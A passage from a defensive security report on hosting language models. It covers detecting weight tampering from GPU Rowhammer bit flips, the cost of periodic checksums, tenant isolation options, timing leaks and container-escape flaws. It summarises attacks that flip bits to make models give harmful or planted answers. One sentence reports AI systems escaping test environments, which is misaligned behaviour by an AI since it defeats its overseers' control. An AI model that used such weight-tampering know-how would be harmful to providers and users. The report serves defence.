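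The check also has to cover the whole model, including the small groups of numbers that 8-bit models keep in 16-bit form. In *SBFA*, no single bit flip in the 8-bit weights of Gemma3-12B reduced its MMLU score to the level of guessing, but 22 different single flips did so when the attacker could also change the 16-bit numbers. *SBFA* also found 18 damaging bits in Llama3.1-8B after excluding the model's most vulnerable part from the search.

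Checking only some of the weights can also miss an attack that plants answers. Guo and colleagues usually changed only the last layer, which turns the model's calculations into a score for each token. When they left that layer alone, the attack on Qwen3-8B still worked, with 5 bit flips when the model was stored in 16-bit form and 17 in 8-bit form.

Earlier systems for image classifiers reduced the work of checking. RADAR (2021) computes a short signature for each group of weights while the classifier runs and sets the whole group to zero if the signature is wrong. NeuroPots (2023) builds unusually sensitive neurons into the model as bait and concentrates its checks on them.

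The papers on both systems report low overheads, but these are a poor guide to how the methods would perform on language models. Llama3.1-8B has about 320 times as many weights as the image classifier ResNet-50. Setting a group of weights to zero also leaves a slightly damaged model in service, whereas a provider with a clean copy can restore the original weights exactly. NeuroPots would also require the provider to modify the customer's model, and an attacker who knew about the bait could try to avoid it.

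Xu and colleagues write that scanning billions of weights takes too many resources to be practical, and Yan and colleagues also describe detection as resource-intensive for language models. A rough calculation suggests that these assessments are too pessimistic for a server that checks its weights periodically.

### The cost of one check a minute

A model with eight billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 16 gigabytes. The A6000's published memory bandwidth is 768 gigabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes at least

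16 / 768 ≈ 0.021 seconds.

A check has to read the weights, and the GPU already reads nearly all of them to generate a single token, so one check takes about as long as one extra token. Checking once a minute would use about 0.035 percent of the GPU's time. A real checksum program might be ten times slower than the memory allows, which would raise the share to 0.35 percent. To avoid a noticeable pause, the provider could check one sixtieth of the model every second.

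A check on the main processor is safer if an attacker might control the GPU's memory, but it takes longer. The A6000's connection to the rest of the server carries at most about 32 gigabytes a second, so copying the weights takes at least half a second. If one processor core can hash two gigabytes a second, hashing them takes another eight seconds. One check a minute would use about 13 percent of that core's time, a small load for a server with dozens of cores.

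The number of altered answers depends on how often the provider checks. Suppose a service handles r requests a second, shares them equally among n copies of the model, and checks each copy every T seconds. If an attacker alters one copy at a random moment, the average number of answers it gives before the next check is

rT / 2n.

The worst case is twice that. The table shows the results for four copies that together handle 20 requests a second.

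| Time between checks | Share of GPU time | Altered copy's answers before detection, on average | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.035% | 150 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 0.0006% | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 1 day | Under 0.0001% | 216,000 | 432,000 |

Not all of these answers would be harmful. After a PrisonBreak attack, ordinary questions would mostly still get ordinary answers, while SilentStriker would affect nearly every user. Checking every minute instead of every day cuts the number of exposed answers by a factor of 1,440 and still uses very little of the GPU's time.

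A check every minute is less effective against an attacker who wants harmful answers for their own use, because they can send requests as soon as the flips succeed and collect several answers before the next check. The provider could check more often, but an attacker who stays on the same GPU could repeat the flips after each reload. Checksums therefore can't replace separating the attacker from the victim.

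### After a mismatch

When a checksum doesn't match, the provider should redirect requests from that copy of the model to the others. It should load a clean replacement from trusted storage onto a different GPU, because the attacker and the weak memory cells may both still be on the first one. Restarting the serving program also clears the key-value cache.

Before erasing the altered model, the provider should save a copy and compare it with the clean version. A few changes in exactly the weights that a known attack would choose suggest an attacker, while changes scattered at random are more likely to come from faulty memory. A sudden rise in the GPU's memory-error counts is a good reason to run the comparison before the next scheduled check.

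The provider also needs a record of which copy answered each request. It can then find every answer the altered copy gave since it last passed a check, warn the customers who received them, and refund charges for overlong answers. In the example above, with one check a minute, there would be a few hundred such answers, few enough for people to review.

These steps assume that the attacker has not taken over the host. Some servers for mixture-of-experts models move experts in and out of memory as requests require them, so checks at fixed times could miss an expert that was in memory only between two checks. The provider therefore needs a separate trusted value for each expert and should check the expert against it whenever the server loads that expert.

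## Ways of sharing hardware, and what each leaves to defend

Checks on a model's memory limit the damage after an attack, but how a provider shares its hardware determines whether an attacker can reach that memory. The five common arrangements differ mainly in who can run native code (programs that execute directly on the machine, unlike prompts) near a customer's weights.

| Arrangement | Who can run native code near the weights | Do the usual assumptions about access hold? |
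|---|---|---|
| A service that accepts only prompts | The provider | No, if the provider runs only code it trusts on hardware it doesn't share |
| A whole GPU for each tenant | Other tenants of the same server | Not for GPU memory, but possibly for main memory |
| A partitioned GPU | Other tenants, in separate parts of the GPU's memory | Probably not, though nobody has tested this thoroughly |
| A time-sliced GPU | Other tenants, in the same GPU memory | Yes, on cards with weak cells |
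| A service that runs customers' own model code | Any customer | It depends on which of the other arrangements the service uses underneath |

The table leaves out the attacker's knowledge of the weights, which depends on the model and is the same in every row.

### Services that accept only prompts

This arrangement is the safest against memory errors because customers can't run programs that hammer memory, but this is true only while nobody else's code runs on the machine.

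Such code can arrive with a downloaded model or an AI agent that has a sandbox (a closed-off place to run programs), as The Next Web points out. If a chatbot writes programs and runs them for its users, they can in effect run native code, so the provider should run these programs on separate machines. Customers' weight files in some older formats can also contain code that runs when the server loads them, whereas newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels.

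The company that sells the prompt service may itself rent its hardware. If it rents a time-sliced GPU, its own users can't attack the model, but other tenants on that GPU can. A business that buys access to the model should ask who else uses the hardware, because it can't find out by testing the service.

### A whole GPU for each tenant

Many cloud companies attach entire GPUs to a customer's virtual machine. Akamai's *NVIDIA RTX PRO™ 6000 Blackwell 8-card GPU instances* (2026) announces machines with eight cards each. GPU servers commonly hold eight cards, so a tenant who rents only one may share the server with seven other tenants using GPUs, while a tenant who rents all eight probably shares it with none.

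Tenants who each have their own card are safe from neighbours directly flipping bits in their GPU memory. However, they may still share the server's main memory, and on vulnerable cards a neighbour who takes over the host can reach every container on it. The provider should therefore give each tenant a virtual machine as well as a card.

ECC is less important for separating tenants here, since someone who hammers their own card mostly damages their own data. That reduces the risk to other tenants at the two cloud companies that *GPUBreach* found renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. ECC still protects against ordinary memory faults and makes it harder to take over the host.

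An attacker could rent a vulnerable card alone, spend days mapping its weak cells, and return if the provider later moves that card into a shared pool. Providers can prevent this by keeping dedicated and shared cards in separate pools. The main drawback is some loss of flexibility in scheduling.

### What hardware partitioning separates

According to NVIDIA's user guide (2021), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides an A100's memory into eight slices and its processors into seven. Each partition combines slices of both and gets its own share of the cache, its own memory controllers and its own paths between them.

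The separate memory controllers should stop Rowhammer. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes each partition as having its own DRAM channels, the connections through which a controller reaches its memory. Each channel has its own banks, so a program in one partition should have no row next to another partition's weights.

Not every GPU has this feature. The next table follows NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*, with the A4000 to A6000 added for comparison.

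| Cards | Memory type | Most partitions per card |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100, H20, H200, B200, GB200 | HBM | 7 |
| A30 | HBM | 4 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | GDDR7 | 4 |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | GDDR7 | 2 |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Not supported |

A provider therefore can't partition the four workstation cards on which *GPUThor* caused bit flips. Yamamoto and Matsuura give three conditions for an attack: a lack of partitioning, GDDR6 memory, and flips that go undetected. They note that rented A6000 and A4000 cards can meet all three.

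*GPUBreach* left out partitioning because partitioning was mainly found on cards with HBM, but Blackwell workstation cards now offer partitions on GDDR7. Nobody has published evidence that those cards are vulnerable, but a provider can't infer that they are safe from tests on HBM.

### Has a memory-error attack crossed a partition?

No published work demonstrates a bit-flip attack that crosses from one GPU partition to another, but this is weak evidence that partitions prevent such attacks. *GPUThor* tested an A30 and *GPUHammer* tested an A100, and neither card produced bit flips, so these tests can't show whether partitions would contain them. A proper test needs a card that supports partitions and has weak memory cells the attacker can flip.

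Most importantly, such a test should examine page tables. An attacker who could flip bits within their own partition might alter their own page table, as in *GPUBreach*. Even if the partitions use separate memory rows, whether the altered entry could then point into another partition depends on further checks in the hardware.

Security also depends on how the provider hands out partitions. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm processor. Tenants there receive partitions through containers that share one copy of NVIDIA's driver, so an attacker who took control of that driver could get around the partitions. On other systems, NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) can give each tenant a virtual machine with its own driver, but vGPU doesn't support Arm.

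Several tenants may also share a partition. NVIDIA's vGPU for Compute documentation describes a mode that uses hardware partitions to separate groups of virtual machines and time-slicing within each group. In a developer post, NVIDIA gives a maximum of 12 virtual machines per partition, or 48 on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. A tenant on such a card could share memory with 11 others even if the provider truthfully calls the GPU partitioned. Providers should therefore promise one tenant per partition, and customers should ask them to.

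### What partitions still leak

Attackers have repeatedly obtained information from other tenants' partitions but haven't changed data there. They do it by measuring how another tenant's activity slightly delays their own work.

Gu and colleagues studied the cache of an H100, which MIG divides between partitions. A program in one partition couldn't push another's data out of the cache, but certain instructions that keep memory operations in order slowed some reads in every partition. Starting a program on the GPU triggers these instructions, and different language models start GPU programs in different patterns. An attacker could therefore tell which model a neighbour was running and estimate the number of input and output tokens.

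The GH200 leaks information in another way, through counters that track how often its GPU uses each region of main memory. The GPU uses these counts to move the busiest data into its own memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all partitions share one pool of counters, which a program could use up by touching about 360 to 380 regions, whether or not the other program was in a separate partition. By observing the effects of this sharing, they told ten GPU programs apart with 94 percent accuracy. A second method, which measured delays in the shared driver, identified language models with roughly 90 percent accuracy or better and estimated the number of tokens they processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

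NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue because it was coarse and because untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection between its chips. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink. NVIDIA's position is more reasonable if the concern is only altered weights, because none of these experiments let a tenant write to a neighbour's memory.

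The leak could still help someone prepare an attack, because it gives them another way to identify the public model that a neighbour runs.

These findings contradict AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, which claims that a workload in one partition cannot affect a workload in another. That claim is too strong for timing, although no published result contradicts it for the contents of memory. *Veiled Pathways* had already found ways to pass information between partitions, one of which relied on the hardware changing its operating frequency. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, sensibly recommends validating such isolation carefully.

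A partition is still a much better boundary than a time slice for tenants who don't trust each other. It removes the physical closeness in memory that Rowhammer needs, and the known leaks don't restore it.

### Time-sliced GPUs

The standard assumptions fit together best under time-slicing. If the model is public and the card has weak memory cells, an attack needs few other conditions to succeed.

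The software for this is easy to obtain. *GPUHammer* names NVIDIA's GPU Operator and Google Kubernetes Engine, Coalson and colleagues assume a system like Run:ai, and AWS documents time-slicing for its Kubernetes service. A company normally runs these tools in its own cluster, where the jobs may all belong to its own staff, so their existence doesn't mean that Google or Amazon puts unrelated customers on one card. The risk arises when the company sells space in its cluster to outsiders.

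A related option, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), lets several programs use the GPU at the same time. According to NVIDIA's 2021 guide, MPS stops them from accessing each other's memory, but they still share memory bandwidth and cache, and a fault in one program can bring down the others. MPS suits programs that cooperate, but it doesn't physically separate strangers' programs to protect them from Rowhammer.

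Restricting each card to one customer's jobs keeps most of the benefit of time-slicing for a customer with many small models.

### Services that run customers' own code

Some hosting services accept a complete package from the customer, including the program that runs the model. Any customer can then run native code, and the service depends on software to confine it.

This software has failed before. In April 2024, the cloud-security company Wiz reported flaws at Hugging Face, a large host of public and private models. A customer could upload a model that gained access beyond its own container, potentially reaching other customers' models. Hugging Face fixed the flaws. In May, Wiz described a flaw at Replicate, which runs customers' models on request. The flaw could have let one customer read other customers' prompts and alter the answers they received. Replicate had fixed it after a private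 report in January.

Neither case required any change to the weights. At Replicate, an attacker could have falsified a model's answers, and a checksum of its weights would still have matched.

Other flaws have exposed the host itself. Many hosting services depend on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit to give containers access to GPUs. NVIDIA patched a flaw in the toolkit in September 2024, patched it again in February 2025 because the first fix was incomplete, and patched another flaw in July 2025. A malicious container could use either flaw to take control of a host whose toolkit has not been updated.

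New flaws continue to appear. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists vulnerabilities in older versions of Triton, NVIDIA's program for serving models, and urges administrators to update. The notice doesn't describe what the flaws allow an attacker to do, so it is evidence only that administrators need to patch.

### Are software flaws the cheaper route?

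For most attackers, a software attack that gives control of the host is probably easier than the takeover in *GPUThor*, at least on a service that is slow to install updates. The software attack works on any type of card, with or without ECC, whereas *GPUThor*'s takeover with ECC on took days to prepare on one particular A6000.

A software attack also scales better, because the same flaw exists on every server that runs the same version, whereas a list of weak cells applies to one card. The Next Web mentions two cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems escaped from test environments, and neither involved a hardware flaw.

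A known software flaw quickly becomes less useful to attackers once providers install the patch. An unknown flaw takes skill to find, and an attacker who has one may have more profitable uses for it than altering a chatbot. Memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer stays vulnerable until the provider replaces the card. Rowhammer could therefore be the more practical remaining attack on a well-maintained service that still time-slices A6000s.

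A provider should secure its software first, because this also blocks many other attacks. The most useful measure is to run each customer's code in its own virtual machine, so that code that escapes from a container reaches only that customer's virtual machine. The provider should also keep its passwords and access keys out of reach of customers' code.

### What confidential computing attests

Confidential computing is meant to keep a tenant's data private even from the company that runs the machine. The tenant works inside a protected virtual machine, and the hardware prevents the host from reading its memory. Gu and colleagues trace NVIDIA's version to the H100 in 2022. Drivers for one GPU followed in February 2024 and for several GPUs in February 2025. When they wrote, no driver combined confidential computing with partitions, so a protected tenant needed at least one whole GPU.

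Before sending any weights, the tenant can ask for attestation, a signed report from the hardware showing that the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether protection is on. The tenant compares these details with the expected values and sends the weights only if the details match.

The GPU's attestation report covers its firmware and settings, and the weights are loaded afterwards. If a weight later changes in GPU memory, the firmware stays the same, so even a fresh report would look correct. Attestation can show that the system was trustworthy when it started, but to learn whether the weights are still intact, the tenant has to compare them with a clean copy. Attestation helps with that comparison by showing that the checking program started unaltered.

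Encryption may not reveal the change either. In confidential computing mode, NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data moving between the protected virtual machine and the GPU but leaves it unencrypted in the card's HBM. A bit flip there would have the same effect on a weight as it would with the mode off.

In encrypted main memory, the effect would be different and in one respect worse. Suppose the hardware encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, a common size, without any check for tampering. One flipped bit then turns the whole block into random data when the processor decrypts it. The block holds eight half-precision weights, and each has a one-half chance of ending up with its leading exponent bit set to 1, which means a magnitude of at least 2. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is

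1 − (1/2)^8 = 255/256, or about 99.6 percent.

Most weights in a language model are far smaller than 2, so a single bit flip in encrypted memory would almost always create at least one extreme value. Encryption would therefore make it very hard to plant a precise change, but it wouldn't prevent sabotage and might make sabotage easier. Some processors can store a check code with each encrypted block, which would expose the error.

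The case for confidential computing is stronger against an attacker who has taken over the host. The hardware should block that attacker from accessing a neighbour's weights, although the effect of *GPUBreach* in this setting is unknown. This extra barrier may justify the expense for the owner of a valuable private model, but it makes little sense as a substitute for ECC or weight checks.

### What isolation costs

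The price of a private GPU depends mostly on how many models could otherwise have shared it. Suppose a card has M gigabytes of memory and each model needs m. Each model is busy for a fraction u of the time, and the provider wants the card busy for no more than a fraction U. The number of models that can share the card is then the smaller of

M / m and U / u,

both rounded down. Giving each model its own card multiplies the number of cards by that figure. The table applies this to an 80-gigabyte card that the provider is willing to keep busy 80 percent of the time.

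| Memory per model | Time each model is busy | Models per shared card | Cards needed with full isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 5% | 8 | 8 times as many |
| 20 GB | 10% | 4 | 4 times as many |
| 20 GB | 40% | 2 | Twice as many |
| 60 GB | 40% | 1 | No more |

Isolation is therefore expensive for small models that are idle most of the time, and almost free for large or busy ones. A model with 70 billion half-precision weights fills 140 gigabytes, so it needs two of these cards and leaves little memory for another tenant. The models that would do the most harm if altered are often large or busy.

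Customers with small models will notice the higher cost of private GPUs in their bills. The Next Web reports that GPU capacity on short contracts already costs twice as much as on long ones, and that private GPUs would raise prices further. A provider that isolates every customer may lose business to one that doesn't, unless customers understand what they are paying for.

Partitioning costs less. An 80-gigabyte A100 provides seven partitions of 10 gigabytes, so it holds seven of the smallest models in the table instead of eight. One eighth of the memory is left over, so the provider pays about 14 percent more per model. Larger partitions waste capacity in other ways. On a 40-gigabyte A100, a model with eight billion half-precision weights takes 16 gigabytes and so needs a 20-gigabyte partition. Two of these partitions use all the card's memory but only six sevenths of its processors. The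 2021 guide lists no size between 10 and 20 gigabytes, so a model that needs 11 gigabytes takes up as much of the card as one that needs 20.

Speed may be the greater loss. On a time-sliced card, a model can use the full memory bandwidth whenever its neighbours are idle, while the smallest partition always has one eighth of it. A single answer could therefore take up to eight times as long on that partition as on an otherwise idle time-sliced card. Partitions work best for steady traffic spread over many small models, and worst for occasional requests that need a quick answer.

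These partitions also don't suit models that span several GPUs. According to NVIDIA's guide, GPUs can't transfer data directly to each other in this mode, and switching the mode on for an A100 requires a reset. As the provider creates and removes partitions of different sizes, the free space can break up into pieces too small for the next customer.

For jobs that can wait, a cheaper way to separate tenants is to give each one the whole card for an hour, then clear the memory and load the next tenant's model from a clean file. If each change takes three minutes, the provider loses 5 percent of the card's time. Two tenants never have data on the card at the same time, so an attacker has no other tenant's data to hammer. This works for overnight document processing but not for a chatbot that must answer at any moment.

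### Defences for each arrangement

The next table lists the most effective measures for each arrangement. Every arrangement also needs software updates, and a provider that offers several should apply the measures for each one.

| Arrangement | Most useful defences | Main risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Separate machines for any code that users or agents can run; weight files that can't contain code; GPUs that no outsider shares | A flaw in the serving software |
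| Whole GPU per tenant | A virtual machine for each tenant; IOMMU on; ECC and memory separation in the server's main memory; separate pools for dedicated and shared cards | Takeover of the host |
| Partitioned GPU | One tenant per partition; a separate driver for each tenant where possible; ECC on | Timing leaks, and page-table attacks that nobody has tested |
| Time-sliced GPU | One customer's jobs per card; if strangers must share, ECC and IOMMU on, no swapping or shared memory pool, and frequent weight checks | Rowhammer on cards with weak cells |
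| Customers' own model code | A virtual machine for each customer; no provider passwords or keys within reach; clean weights on a separate machine; the measures for whichever kind of GPU sharing the service uses | New software escapes |
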